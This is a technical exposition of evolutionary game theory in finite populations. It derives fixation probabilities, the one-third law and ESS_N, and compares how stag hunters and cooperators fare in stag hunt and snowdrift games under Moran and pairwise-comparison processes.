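Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if no opponent can earn more than the player who uses it. With two strategies, A is insuperable if its payoff against B, b, exceeds B's payoff against A, c. This can hold even when B earns more than A against either opponent, as in their example with a = 2, b = 5, c = 4 and d = 8. When A meets B, A gets 5 and B gets 4, and in a population of two these are the only payoffs that matter. Taylor and colleagues describe strategies with b > c as spiteful and prove that selection favours their takeover, and opposes the other strategy's, in every sufficiently small population. Defectors have this advantage in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game because they earn more than cooperators when the two meet.

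### The fixation condition under weak selection

Comparing the exact fixation probability, 1/(q_0 + q_1 + … + q_(N−1)), with 1/N is difficult in general but simple when selection is weak.

Let D_i be the payoff difference π_A − π_B when there are i cooperators. Under weak selection, the ratio of downward to upward steps at i is approximately 1 − wD_i. Multiplying the ratios and dropping terms in w² and higher gives

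q_k ≈ 1 − w(D_1 + D_2 + … + D_k).

The difference D_1 appears in every product from q_1 to q_(N−1), which makes N − 1 times. D_2 appears N − 2 times, and D_i appears N − i times. The sum of all the q_k is therefore N minus w times a weighted sum of the payoff differences, and its reciprocal is

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × [(N − 1)D_1 + (N − 2)D_2 + … + D_(N−1)].

A lone cooperator has a better chance than a neutral mutant if the weighted sum is positive. Payoff differences count for more while cooperators are rare, but those in later states count too. Inserting the average payoffs and adding up the terms turns the condition into

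a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

Nowak and colleagues derived this inequality for the Moran process. It also holds for pairwise comparison with the Fermi function. For N = 2 it reduces to b > c, like the invasion condition. For large N, the terms without N become negligible and leave

a + 2b > c + 2d.

Dividing both sides of the inequality by 3 gives the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in a population where one third of the members cooperate. The inequality is therefore an instance of the one-third law, which states that in a large population under weak selection, a lone mutant takes over more often than a neutral one if its strategy earns more than the residents' when it makes up one third of the population. In a coordination game, a strategy earns more than the other when its frequency is above its interior equilibrium x*, so the condition holds if x* < 1/3. In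 a coexistence game, a strategy earns more when its frequency is below x*, so the condition holds if x* > 1/3.

Under the one-third law, selection can oppose the takeover of a mutant that invades easily. Chalub and Souza consider a hawk-dove game with a resource worth 3 and an injury that costs 10, in which the equilibrium share of hawks is 3/10. A lone hawk among many doves earns 3, twice as much as a dove. At a share of one third, however, hawks earn 0.83 and doves earn 1, so selection opposes the hawk's takeover in large populations. For very weak selection, the exact inequality gives a threshold of N = 20, below which selection favours the hawk's takeover.

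### A bad start and a good start

The running stag hunt has x* = 1/2, so a lone stag hunter never meets the condition. Raising the payoff for a joint stag hunt from 4 to 6, with S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2 as before, moves the equilibrium to 1/4. A lone stag hunter still earns 1, while each hare hunter earns (2N − 1)/(N − 1), which is always more than 2. Selection therefore opposes the stag hunter's invasion in a population of any size. The fixation condition is nevertheless

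8N − 13 > 7N − 5,

so selection favours the stag hunter's takeover once N exceeds 8.

In the running snowdrift game, a lone cooperator earns 2. It earns more than the defectors, and so can invade, when 2(N − 1) > 4 + (N − 2), which requires N to exceed 4. The cooperator's fixation condition is 7N − 8 > 6N, which again requires N to exceed 8. With five, six or seven individuals, the cooperator can invade but takes over less often than a neutral mutant.

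To first order in w, the two mutants have exactly the same fixation probability in a population of any size:

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + w(N − 8)/(6N).

They reach it in opposite ways, as the weighted payoff differences for a population of twelve show.

| Lone mutant, N = 12 | Mutants earn less | Mutants earn more | Weighted losses | Weighted gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter (R = 6) | With 1 to 3 | With 5 to 11 | −22.5 | 30.5 | 8 |
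| Snowdrift cooperator | With 6 to 11 | With 1 to 4 | −10.2 | 18.2 | 8 |

The stag hunter's losses carry the largest weights, but its gains are larger and extend over more states. The snowdrift cooperator gains where the weights are large and loses where they are small. In both cases, selection raises the fixation probability only modestly, from 5% to about 5.1% in a population of 20 with w = 0.01.

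### Why one third

The derivation doesn't explain why one third is the share that matters. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explained it by counting the opponents a player meets during an invasion attempt, from the appearance of a single mutant until its line dies out or takes over.

In the Moran process, a population that starts with one neutral mutant spends an average of N/j steps with j mutants. In many of these steps, the offspring replaces an individual of its own type, so payoff differences have no effect. A step changes the number of mutants with probability 2j(N − j)/N². Multiplying the two expressions gives the average number of these effective steps, 2(N − j)/N, which is proportional to N − j, matching the weights N − i in the derivation above.

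For a population of four, the numbers are small enough to follow.

| Mutants | Steps | Share that change the number | Effective steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3/8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3/8 | 0.5 |

A mutant has three resident partners in the first state, two in the second and one in the third. Over all effective steps it meets 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 7 residents and, by the same calculation, 2 mutants. A resident meets 5 mutants and 4 residents. For N = 4, the coefficients of a, b, c and d in the fixation condition are 2, 7, 5 and 4. In general the counts are N − 2, 2N − 1, N + 1 and 2N − 4, each multiplied by (N − 1)/3.

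As N grows, both types come to meet residents twice as often as they meet mutants. Encounters with residents are more common because most mutant lines die out while they are still small. Mutants then earn (a + 2b)/3 on average and residents earn (c + 2d)/3, and the one-third law compares these two averages. Weak selection hardly changes the effective steps, so the neutral count remains valid to first order.

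Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that measuring a fixation probability directly takes a number of repeated invasions comparable to the population size, whereas the one-third law requires only one comparison of fitness in a large population with one third mutants. This shortcut requires payoffs that are linear in x. For other payoffs, they show that the average of (1 − x)(π_A − π_B) over x from 0 to 1 must be positive.

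### Stability and the eight scenarios

Selection can oppose a mutant's invasion and still make it more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, so Nowak and colleagues proposed a concept for finite populations that is stricter than the original ESS. A resident strategy is evolutionarily stable in a population of size N (ESS_N) if selection opposes both the invasion and the fixation of a lone mutant, meaning that the mutant earns less than the residents and its fixation probability is below 1/N.

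In small populations, neither ESS nor ESS_N implies the other. In large populations under weak selection, ESS_N is stricter. In the stag hunt with R = 6, both strategies are evolutionarily stable in the original sense, but once N exceeds 8, only stag hunting is ESS_N. Hare hunting fails the test because selection favours takeover by a lone stag hunter, even though the stag hunter initially earns less than the hare hunters.

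Taylor and colleagues classified games by whether each strategy can invade the other and whether each takes over more often than a neutral mutant. These four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers, of which only eight can occur. If A can invade B but B cannot invade A, A earns more than B in every mixed state, because the payoff difference between them changes linearly with the number of A players. Selection then favours A's takeover and opposes B's. Swapping A and B gives a second scenario.

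The landscape of the q_k explains the remaining six scenarios. A lone A player takes over more often than a neutral mutant if the average of the N values q_0, …, q_(N−1) is below the first value, which is 1. For a lone B player, the average must be below the last value. If neither strategy can invade, the landscape is a hill with its lowest points at the ends. The average cannot be lower than both ends, so selection favours takeover by only A, only B or neither. If both can invade, the landscape is a valley with its highest points at the ends. The average cannot be higher than both ends, so selection favours takeover by only A, only B or both.

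Under weak selection, each running game passes through three scenarios as N grows.

| N | Running stag hunt | Running snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Only defectors invade; selection favours only their takeover | Only defectors invade; selection favours only their takeover |
| 5 to 7 | Neither strategy invades; selection favours takeover by defectors | Both strategies invade; selection favours takeover only by defectors |
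| 9 or more | Neither strategy invades; selection opposes both takeovers | Both strategies invade; selection favours both takeovers |

With four individuals, one invasion comparison is tied in each game, and with eight, one fixation comparison is tied to first order. Defection in the snowdrift game is ESS_N in a population of two or three, although it is never evolutionarily stable in an infinite one. In the running stag-hunt example, stag hunting becomes ESS_N only once N exceeds 8. When N is below 8, selection favours takeover by a lone hare hunter, even at sizes where the hare hunter initially earns less than the stag hunters.

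### Where the one-third law fails

The derivation dropped higher powers of w, and the number of ratios in each product grows with the population, so N times w must be small, not just w. The stag hunt with R = 6 shows how quickly stronger selection reverses the result. In a population of 20 under pairwise comparison, a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 5.3% at β = 0.1, slightly above the neutral 5%. This probability falls below 5% at about β = 0.18 and is only 0.8% at β = 1, because stronger selection makes it much harder for stag hunters to spread while they are rare.

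A larger population can have the same effect while the payoffs and w stay fixed. Taylor and colleagues analysed a stag hunt with payoffs R = 2.9, S = 1.8, T = 2.2 and P = 2, and fitness equal to payoff. Its interior equilibrium is 2/9, well below one third. A lone stag hunter is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant in populations of 10 to 76. In smaller populations, hare hunters benefit too much from having one more stag hunter to meet than each stag hunter has. In larger ones, selection against rare stag hunters is too strong.

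Ohtsuki and colleagues generalised this to other coordination games in which w is small but Nw need not be. If x* is above 1/3, selection never favours takeover by a lone mutant, whatever the value of Nw. If x* is below 1/3, selection can favour takeover, but the larger Nw is, the closer x* must be to zero. In the limit of large Nw, selection does not favour takeover in any coordination game.

A statement about "weak selection and a large population" is therefore ambiguous. Sample and Allen distinguished two ways of taking the limits. In the first, each population size is fixed while w shrinks towards zero, and only then does N grow. In the second, w is fixed while N grows without limit, and only then does w shrink. The one-third law belongs to the first order. In the second, selection favours takeover by a lone A player, apart from borderline cases, if

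b > d and a + b ≥ c + d.

A stag hunter cannot meet this condition because b < d. In a coexistence game, b > d holds, and the second inequality requires x* to be at least 1/2 instead of 1/3. The running snowdrift game has x* = 1/2, which just meets the condition, so selection favours takeover by a lone cooperator in either order. Raising T from 4 to 4.5 moves x* to 0.4, between the two thresholds, and the two orders then lead to opposite results.

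The neutral benchmark, 1/N, falls as the population grows, so a mutant whose chance of taking over stays above it may still become less likely to take over. In *More can be better*, Pires and Broom (2022) studied the fixation probability itself for all 24 orderings of four different payoffs. In half of the orderings, they found cases where a lone mutant is more likely to fix in a larger population. One such case is a stag hunt with R = 13, S = 0.5, T = 3 and P = 1, where fitness equals payoff. The stag hunter's chance rises from 14.3% in a population of two to 15.5% in a population of six, then declines towards zero. Pires and Broom suggest that earlier work missed such increases because it assumed weak selection, under which the term 1/N dominates.

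The one-third law holds for many ways of updating a population, including the Moran and Wright–Fisher processes, but not for all. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, showed that pairwise comparison obeys it if the probability of imitation is positive at equal payoffs and changes in proportion to small payoff differences. They also constructed a rule in which imitation depends on the cube of the payoff difference. Small differences then have almost no effect, so the first-order term disappears, and the sign of the remaining term generally does not change at one third. A Moran process in which fitness depends on the cube of payoff breaks the law in the same way.

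### Small mutations in an n-player snowdrift game

Biologists who study gradual evolution often assume that an infinite-population model is reliable when the population is large and each mutation has a tiny effect. Molina and Earn (2021) showed in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* that neither condition guarantees this. In their snowdrift game, players choose how much to contribute rather than whether to. Groups of n players form at random from a population of N. A player who contributes x to a group total of τ receives B(τ) − C(x), the benefit of the total minus the cost of the player's own contribution. All residents contribute X, and a mutant contributes slightly more or less.

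At what Molina and Earn call a singular strategy, a tiny change in contribution has no first-order effect on relative payoff, so the curvatures of the benefit and cost functions, B″ and C″, determine whether mutants or residents earn more. If each additional unit of contribution adds more benefit than the last (B″ > 0), mutants do better relative to residents as mutants become more common. If a lone mutant also earns less than the residents, the competition between two almost identical contributions resembles a stag hunt.

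Molina and Earn studied the case in which B″ is positive. Let r be the ratio of the two curvatures, C″(X)/B″(nX). They proved that selection opposes the invasion of all sufficiently similar mutants but favours their fixation if r lies between two bounds:

(N − n)/(N − 1) < r < [(N − n)/(N − 1)] × [1 + 2(n − 1)/N].

The lower bound ensures that a lone mutant earns less than the residents, and the upper bound ensures that two or more mutants earn more. The result holds for a class of processes that change the number of mutants by at most one per step. Suitable benefit and cost functions exist for every population size N above n, however large.

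The upper bound is stricter than it needs to be. Tiny mutations produce tiny payoff differences, so selection is weak and the weights N − i apply here too. Mutants can have lower payoffs than residents until they make up almost a third of the population and still take over more often than neutral mutants would.

Molina and Earn tested one such game in simulations with 200 individuals and groups of five. The singular contribution was 0.2571, close to the value of 0.2506 that is evolutionarily stable in an infinite population. They simulated ten million invasions for each mutant contribution. Mutants whose contributions were close to the residents' took over more often than the 0.5% expected of a neutral mutant, although each earned less than the residents when it first appeared.

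They also found a condition under which the infinite-population model gives the right answer. Let X* be a contribution that is evolutionarily stable in an infinite population. If

(2n − 1)B″(nX*) < C″(X*),

then every sufficiently large finite population has a singular strategy close to X* that resists both invasion and fixation by small mutations. This is true for any selection process in which the type with the higher average fitness tends to increase. The inequality means that mutants earn less than residents even when only one resident is left, so they have no later gains to make up for their bad start. It always holds if additional contributions bring constant or diminishing benefits. If benefits accelerate and groups have five members, C″ must be more than nine times B″. In the simulated game the two curvatures are almost equal. When the inequality is reversed, some selection processes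 favour the mutants' takeover and others oppose it, however large the population is.

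## Which strategy takes over in the stag hunt

In the running stag-hunt example, a lone stag hunter and a lone hare hunter both take over less often than a neutral mutant if selection is weak and the population has at least nine members. Stronger selection makes the gap much wider. In a population of 20, a neutral mutant takes over with probability 5%, compared with 0.29% for a lone hare hunter and 0.039% for a lone stag hunter under pairwise comparison with β = 1.

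### One hill for both mutants

To take over, a lone mutant of either type has to get past the region near the interior equilibrium x*, where the q_k are largest. Both fixation probabilities have the sum q_0 + … + q_(N−1) in the denominator, so both are small if the largest q_k is much greater than q_0 and q_(N−1).

Antal and Scheuring calculated how the height of the hill depends on N by replacing a sum with an integral. The height log q_k is the sum of the logarithms of p⁻/p⁺ in the first k mixed states. In a large population this ratio hardly differs between neighbouring states, so the sum is approximately N times an integral over the share of stag hunters. They used the Moran process, but the calculation is easier for pairwise comparison, where the logarithm of the ratio is −β(π_A − π_B). In the running example this is β(1 − 2x), and the integral from 0 to x gives

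log q_k ≈ βN × x(1 − x), with x = k/N.

The maximum is βN/4, at x = 1/2. Both fixation probabilities therefore contain the factor exp(−βN/4). At β = 1, adding four individuals to the population divides the probability of a takeover by about 2.7.

In other stag hunts, the height of the hill is βN times the area of a triangle. The stag hunters' disadvantage shrinks linearly from P − S, when they are very rare, to zero at x*, so the area for a lone stag hunter's lineage is (P − S)x*/2. A lone hare hunter's lineage climbs from the other side, where the area is (R − T)(1 − x*)/2. In the running example, both areas are 1/4.

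The number of terms that matter near the top grows in proportion to √(N/β). Adding them up gives approximate fixation probabilities for the running example in a large population:

lone stag hunter: √(β/(πN)) × e^(−β(N + 3)/4),

lone hare hunter: √(β/(πN)) × e^(−β(N − 5)/4).

The integral alone gives N in both exponents, without the 3 and the −5. The exact hill is about 3β/4 higher than βN/4 however large the population is, which roughly halves the stag hunter's chance at β = 1. For the Moran process, Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018) proved in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* that Antal and Scheuring's exponents are right, but that the integral also leaves out a constant factor that does not approach 1 as N grows.

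| N (β = 1) | Lone stag hunter | Lone hare hunter | Neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 149 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,554 | 1 in 346 | 1 in 20 |
| 40 | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 80 | 1 in 16 billion | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 80 |

This exponential decline happens only if β stays the same as the population grows. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the hill stays the same height. If, as Traulsen and colleagues assume, players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them, the height grows with the square of N.

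Souza and colleagues proved that in the Moran process with a fixed selection intensity, selection opposes both takeovers in any coordination game once the population is large enough. That can require hundreds of individuals. One of their examples is a stag hunt with R = 2.3, S = 1.89, T = 2.2 and P = 2.1, where fitness equals payoff. A lone hare hunter takes over more often than a neutral mutant in a population of 100, but less often in a population of 300.

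### Starting with several stag hunters

Without selection, five mutants are five times as likely to take over as one. In the running stag hunt example, with N = 20 and β = 1, two stag hunters are 3.9 times as likely to take over as one, three are 11 times as likely, and five are 64 times as likely.

Traulsen and colleagues' formula for any starting number k uses the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. With averaged payoffs, it becomes for the running example

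φ_k ≈ [erf(z_k) − erf(z_0)]/[erf(z_N) − erf(z_0)],

where z_k = (k − k*) × √(β/(N − 1)).

Here k* = (N + 2)/2 is the number of stag hunters at which both strategies earn the same payoff. For stag hunts with other payoffs, k* changes and β is multiplied by (R − S − T + P)/2. Because log q_k is quadratic in k, the q_k form a bell curve, and φ_k is the share of the area under this curve that lies to the left of the starting point.

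In a population of 20, k* is 11. The table gives the exact probability that the stag hunters take over.

| Stag hunters at the start (N = 20) | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| β = 0.1 | 20% | 36% | 53% | 71% | 87% |
| β = 1 | 2.5% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| β = 5 | below 0.001% | 1.3% | 50% | 98.7% | above 99.99% |
| Moran process, fitness equal to payoff | 7% | 23% | 48% | 72% | 90% |

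As selection grows stronger, the probability that stag hunters take over changes more abruptly around a starting number of 11. In the limit of infinite β, the population always moves towards the strategy that earns more, so fewer than 11 stag hunters always disappear and more than 11 always take over. Traulsen and colleagues point out that the Moran process never produces such an abrupt switch. Even when fitness equals payoff, its curve for 20 individuals remains smooth.

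The curve also becomes steeper as the population grows, if the starting point is measured as a share of the population. The probability that stag hunters take over rises from about 16% to 84% between k* − √((N − 1)/(2β)) and k* + √((N − 1)/(2β)). At β = 1, this range extends about 3 individuals (15% of the population) on either side of k* when N = 20, and about 32 (1.6%) when N = 2,000. A population that starts with 40% stag hunters ends up all stag hunters with probability 16% if N = 20, 6% if N = 100 and about 0.0003% if N = 1,000.

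*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* gives a similar formula for coordination games under the Moran process. It treats the starting share x as a continuous variable and uses the cumulative normal distribution, Φ:

φ(x) ≈ [Φ((x − x*)/σ) − Φ(−x*/σ)]/[Φ((1 − x*)/σ) − Φ(−x*/σ)],

where σ = 1/√(βN(R − T + P − S)).

In this formula, β is the selection intensity of the Moran process. It must decrease as N grows, but more slowly than 1/N, so βN still increases without limit. As a result, σ approaches zero and the curve becomes a step at x*. In the running example, σ = 1/√(2βN), the same width as in the error-function formula for large N.

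As the population grows, the fixation probability from a start at x* approaches one half, even if x* is far from the middle. In the paper's example, a coordination game with x* = 1/5, a population that starts at x* has an even chance of ending up with either strategy, although one strategy wins from four fifths of the possible starting points. This is because the hill falls equally on both sides near its top, and in a large population the parts farther away contribute almost nothing to the sum.

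When a large population starts away from x*, the finite model and the replicator equation therefore predict the same winning strategy. Both strategies have a substantial chance of taking over only if the population starts close to x*.

### Stag hunter against hare hunter

A lone mutant of either strategy usually fails in a large population, but one strategy's mutants may succeed far more often than the other's. If new mutants keep arriving, that strategy will be the more common one over time.

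The lone hare hunter's chance divided by the lone stag hunter's is q_(N−1). Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, worked it out for pairwise comparison:

hare hunter's chance/stag hunter's chance = exp(−β × [D_1 + D_2 + … + D_(N−1)]).

D_i is again the payoff difference π_A − π_B when there are i stag hunters. Every state counts equally in this sum, whereas the one-third law gives more weight to states in which the mutant is rare. The sum is N(R + S − T − P)/2 − (R − P). In the notation a, b, c, d, it is positive, and the lone stag hunter has the better chance, if

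a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

The inequality does not contain the selection intensity β, so changing β affects how much better one mutant's chance is, but not which mutant has the better chance. According to Antal and colleagues, Kandori and colleagues obtained the same inequality in 1993 for a model in which mutation is random but selection always moves the population towards the better strategy.

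As N grows, the inequality approaches R + S > T + P, the condition for stag hunting to be risk-dominant. Comparing the two triangles gives the same condition, because stag hunters have the lower hill to climb if (P − S)x* is smaller than (R − T)(1 − x*). If one strategy is risk-dominant, the ratio of its fixation probability to the other's grows exponentially with N, even though both probabilities shrink.

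In a smaller population, risk dominance is not quite enough for stag hunters. The inequality can be rearranged as

N(R + S − T − P) > 2(R − P).

The right-hand side is positive in every stag hunt, so stag hunting must be risk-dominant by some margin for a lone stag hunter to have the better chance of taking over. If R in the running example rises from 4 to 4.1, stag hunting becomes risk-dominant, but a lone hare hunter still has the better chance in populations of fewer than 42. If R rises to 6, this threshold falls to 4.

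With R = 4, neither strategy is risk-dominant and the left-hand side is zero. Only the factor e^(2β) remains, which favors hare hunters because they have an additional stag-hunting partner. Antal and colleagues showed that this factor disappears if individuals also play against themselves. The condition is then R + S > T + P in a population of any size, and the two mutants in the running example have equal chances of taking over.

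The inequality applies to many other updating rules that change the population by at most one individual per step. Antal and colleagues require only that payoffs from different partners add up and that only the payoff difference makes one type more likely to spread than the other. If both sides of the inequality are equal, stag hunters have the same payoff disadvantage when there are i of them as hare hunters have when there are i hare hunters. The dynamics are then symmetric between the two types, whatever function converts payoff differences into probabilities of imitation. The result does not extend to all games with more than two players. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2013) reports that in such games the ranking of two strategies can change with the strength of selection and the choice of imitation function.

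### Payoff ratios in the Moran process

The Moran process with linear fitness does not meet the second requirement, because an individual's chance of reproducing depends on fitness ratios. This makes no difference under weak selection or with exponential fitness, the example given in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025). But when fitness equals payoff, risk dominance can predict the wrong strategy.

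In a population of 20, a lone stag hunter earns 1 and each hare hunter earns 2.05. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns 3, while each stag hunter earns 3.84. The lone hunters' payoff disadvantages are similar, at 1.05 and 0.84, but the hare hunters' fitness is 2.05 times that of the lone stag hunter, while the stag hunters' fitness is only 1.28 times that of the lone hare hunter. The same payoff difference has a larger effect on relative fitness when payoffs are low, and payoffs in a stag hunt are lowest when stag hunters are rare.

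Multiplying the ratios for all 19 mixed states gives 7.9, so the lone hare hunter is almost eight times as likely to take over as the lone stag hunter (2.6% versus 0.33%). If individuals also played against themselves, the factor would still be 2.8 in the Moran process but exactly 1 under pairwise comparison. The exclusion of self-play therefore explains only part of the hare hunter's advantage in the Moran process.

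Antal and Scheuring's integral shows how this advantage depends on population size. For large N, the hare hunter's chance divided by the stag hunter's grows like q̃(1)^N, where

log q̃(1) = average of log π_B − average of log π_A,

with both averages taken over all values of x from 0 to 1. Risk dominance compares the averages of the payoffs themselves, which are 2.5 for both strategies in the running example. Averaging logarithms amounts to comparing geometric means, which are lower for payoffs that vary more. A stag hunter's payoff ranges from 1 to 4 and a hare hunter's only from 2 to 3, so their geometric means are 2.34 and 2.48. This makes q̃(1) about 1.063. The hare hunter's advantage therefore grows by about 6% with each additional individual, to a factor of roughly 1,000 in a population of 100. Under pairwise comparison it is e^(2β) at every population size.

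Raising R to 4.3 makes stag hunting risk-dominant, but the geometric means still favour hare hunters. In large populations, a lone hare hunter is then more likely to take over than a lone stag hunter under this Moran process, but less likely under pairwise comparison. Which result applies depends on whether payoffs affect reproduction through their ratios or their differences, which the payoff matrix does not specify.

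Each strategy's fixation probability still falls exponentially with population size N, but the rates differ. In the running example with fitness equal to payoff, the stag hunter's probability contains the factor e^(−0.141N) and the hare hunter's contains e^(−0.080N). The constant factor that Souza and colleagues added noticeably improves the estimate even in a small population. For a lone stag hunter among 20 individuals, the exact probability is 0.33%. The integral without the constant factor gives 0.48%, and their formula gives 0.31%.

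### Why a larger stag may not be enough

Making the stag more valuable by raising R moves x* towards zero and makes stag hunting risk-dominant. Under weak selection, a lone stag hunter in a population of 100 is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if R is above 5.06.

But a lone stag hunter earns S, whatever the value of a shared stag. A few stag hunters still meet mostly hare hunters, and when there are i of them, R adds only R(i − 1)/(N − 1) to each one's average payoff. In a large population with a fixed R, the first part of the hill therefore hardly depends on R. In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, Antal and Scheuring approximate this part as q_k ≈ (P/S)^k, which contains neither R nor T.

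With the other payoffs unchanged at S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, the height of the hill under pairwise comparison is approximately

βN/(2(R − 2)).

The hill gets lower as R increases and higher as the population size N increases. Its height stays constant as N grows only if R − 2 grows in proportion to N.

| R (N = 100, β = 1) | Interior equilibrium x* | Lone stag hunter's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 in 2.7 trillion |
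| 10 | 1/8 | 0.012% |
| 20 | 1/18 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 1/48 | 5.6% |

A neutral mutant takes over with probability 1%, and a lone stag hunter needs an R of a little over 23 to match that. At R = 10, its chance is about e^292 times a lone hare hunter's, but it still takes over only about once in 8,000 attempts. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two mutants whether either has a realistic chance. Antal and Scheuring found that the few successful takeovers are quick, so the main obstacle is their low probability rather than the time they take.

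With Skyrms's payoffs, a lone stag hunter gets nothing. In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, it therefore has zero fitness and never reproduces, so its chance of taking over is zero however large the reward R for hunting stag together. If the population starts with two stag hunters, each earns R/(N − 1), and a takeover becomes possible.

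## Which strategy takes over in the snowdrift game

In a large population, the starting mix of strategies hardly affects which one takes over in the snowdrift game, whereas it nearly always determines the outcome in the stag hunt. Selection in the snowdrift game first moves the population to a mixture near x* = 1/2, wherever it began, and chance later removes one of the two strategies. Which one disappears depends on whether chance more easily eliminates the last few cooperators or the last few defectors.

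### A population that forgets where it started

If selection is strong, a population of 20 will almost certainly reach 10 cooperators before either strategy disappears, whether it starts with 5 cooperators or 15. From then on, the chance of ending up all cooperators is the same in both cases, so φ_k is nearly the same for every k in the middle of the range.

Traulsen and colleagues found this plateau in the running snowdrift game under pairwise comparison. In a population of 20, it extends from about 25% to 75% cooperators, and its height is about 15% for β = 0.05 and about 2% for β = 0.1. With averaged payoffs, the corresponding values of β are 0.95 and 1.9. The table gives the exact probability that cooperators take over.

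| Cooperators at the start (N = 20) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| β = 0.95 | 7.6% | 14.2% | 15.5% | 17.9% | 49.2% |
| β = 1.9 | 1.88% | 2.39% | 2.40% | 2.45% | 16.1% |
| Moran process, fitness equal to payoff | 16% | 39% | 50% | 62% | 88% |

The height of the plateau follows from the landscape of the q_k. φ_k is the share of the sum q_0 + … + q_(N−1) that lies to the left of k. If k is in the valley, the left part consists mainly of q_0 and its neighbours, and the right part mainly of q_(N−1) and its neighbours. In the running game the terms shrink at almost the same rate from either edge towards the middle, so the neighbours increase both parts by almost the same factor, which cancels. What remains is

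plateau height ≈ q_0/(q_0 + q_(N−1)) = 1/(1 + e^(2β)).

With summed payoffs, the exponent becomes 2β(N − 1). For N = 20, this gives 13.0% at β = 0.05 and 2.2% at β = 0.1, while the exact values at the middle of the range are 15.5% and 2.4%. The estimates are low because the terms shrink a little more slowly from the left edge, which adds weight to the left part.

The exponent 2β again arises because each defector has one more cooperating partner than each cooperator has. The effect of this advantage in a large population depends on whether payoffs are summed or averaged. With summed payoffs and β = 0.1, doubling the population from 20 to 40 lowers the plateau from 2% to 0.04%. With averaged payoffs, the plateau does not fall as N grows, and at β = 1 it approaches 11.9%.

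Outside the plateau, the curve is steep. At β = 1.9, a population of 19 cooperators and one defector becomes all cooperators only 16% of the time, because the lone defector usually multiplies until the population reaches the mixture. Souza and colleagues proved for the Moran process that the curve of any coexistence game has this general shape, with increments that shrink up to a single turning point and then grow. They also proved that the curve crosses the neutral line, k/N, at most once. It crosses if selection favours takeover by a lone mutant of each strategy, and otherwise stays on one side. The same argument applies to pairwise comparison, where the curve for β = 0.95 crosses the line and the curve for β = 1.9 lies entirely below it.

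The Moran process shows hardly any plateau at N = 20, because selection near the mixture is only about as strong as under pairwise comparison with β = 0.4. In a population of 100, the valley is much deeper. Ten cooperators take over with probability 98%, and starting with more makes almost no difference.

### Surviving the first few steps

The plateau in the Moran process approaches either 0 or 1 as the population grows, unless the two edges of the valley are exactly balanced. Antal and Scheuring worked out what this implies for a lone mutant.

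With fitness equal to payoff, the terms at the left edge are close to 1, P/S, (P/S)² and so on, as in the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game P is smaller than S, so these terms shrink and add up to S/(S − P). If the rest of the sum is negligible, the lone cooperator's fixation probability approaches

1 − P/S.

The rest is negligible if the right edge, q_(N−1), shrinks as the population grows. It changes roughly like e^(NI), where I is the integral that compared the two lone mutants in the stag hunt, the average of log π_B minus the average of log π_A. In a coexistence game it also decides whether a mutant has a realistic chance at all:

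| Sign of I | Lone cooperator | Lone defector |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Approaches 1 − P/S | Shrinks like e^(NI) |
| Positive | Shrinks like e^(−NI) | Approaches 1 − R/T |

The favoured mutant's limiting fixation probability equals the chance that its line survives while it is still rare. A line that survives this stage grows until the population reaches the mixture, and in a large population the mixture almost always ends with the loss of the other strategy. The limit does not depend on population size or on the mutant's payoff once its strategy is common.

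In the running game, the average of log π_B is 0.848 and the average of log π_A is 0.910, so I is −0.061 and the Moran process favours cooperators. A lone cooperator earns twice as much as the defectors around it, and its chance of taking over approaches 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A lone defector earns 4 against the cooperators' 3, and its descendants survive the early phase with probability 1/4. But they then become part of the same mixture, from which defectors eventually disappear, so the lone defector's fixation probability approaches zero even though selection favours its invasion in a population of any size.

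Souza and colleagues proved that in a large population the same strategy wins from every fixed starting share strictly between 0 and 1. They remark that this seems paradoxical, since the replicator equation predicts lasting coexistence, and they expect the explanation to be how quickly the time to fixation grows with N. They also confirmed that Antal and Scheuring's limits for the favoured mutant are exact. Replacing a sum with an integral left out a constant factor in the stag hunt, but in the snowdrift game the terms that determine the result are at the edge, where the error vanishes.

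Selection therefore cannot favour both takeovers in a very large population with a fixed selection intensity, unless I is exactly zero. For payoffs R = 2, S = 2.1, T = 2.2 and P = 1.85, Souza and colleagues found that a lone cooperator and a lone defector are each more likely to take over than a neutral mutant when N = 50, but only the cooperator is when N = 250. In the running game with fitness equal to payoff, a lone defector is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant once the population exceeds about 70.

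### Opposite winners from the same payoffs

In the running example, a different strategy wins under pairwise comparison than under the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff. The table compares the two processes, with β = 1 for pairwise comparison. In each case, a single mutant starts among N − 1 residents of the other type.

| N | Moran: lone cooperator | Moran: lone defector | Pairwise: lone cooperator | Pairwise: lone defector |
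|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 11 | 13.5% | 17.6% | 7.1% | 52.4% |
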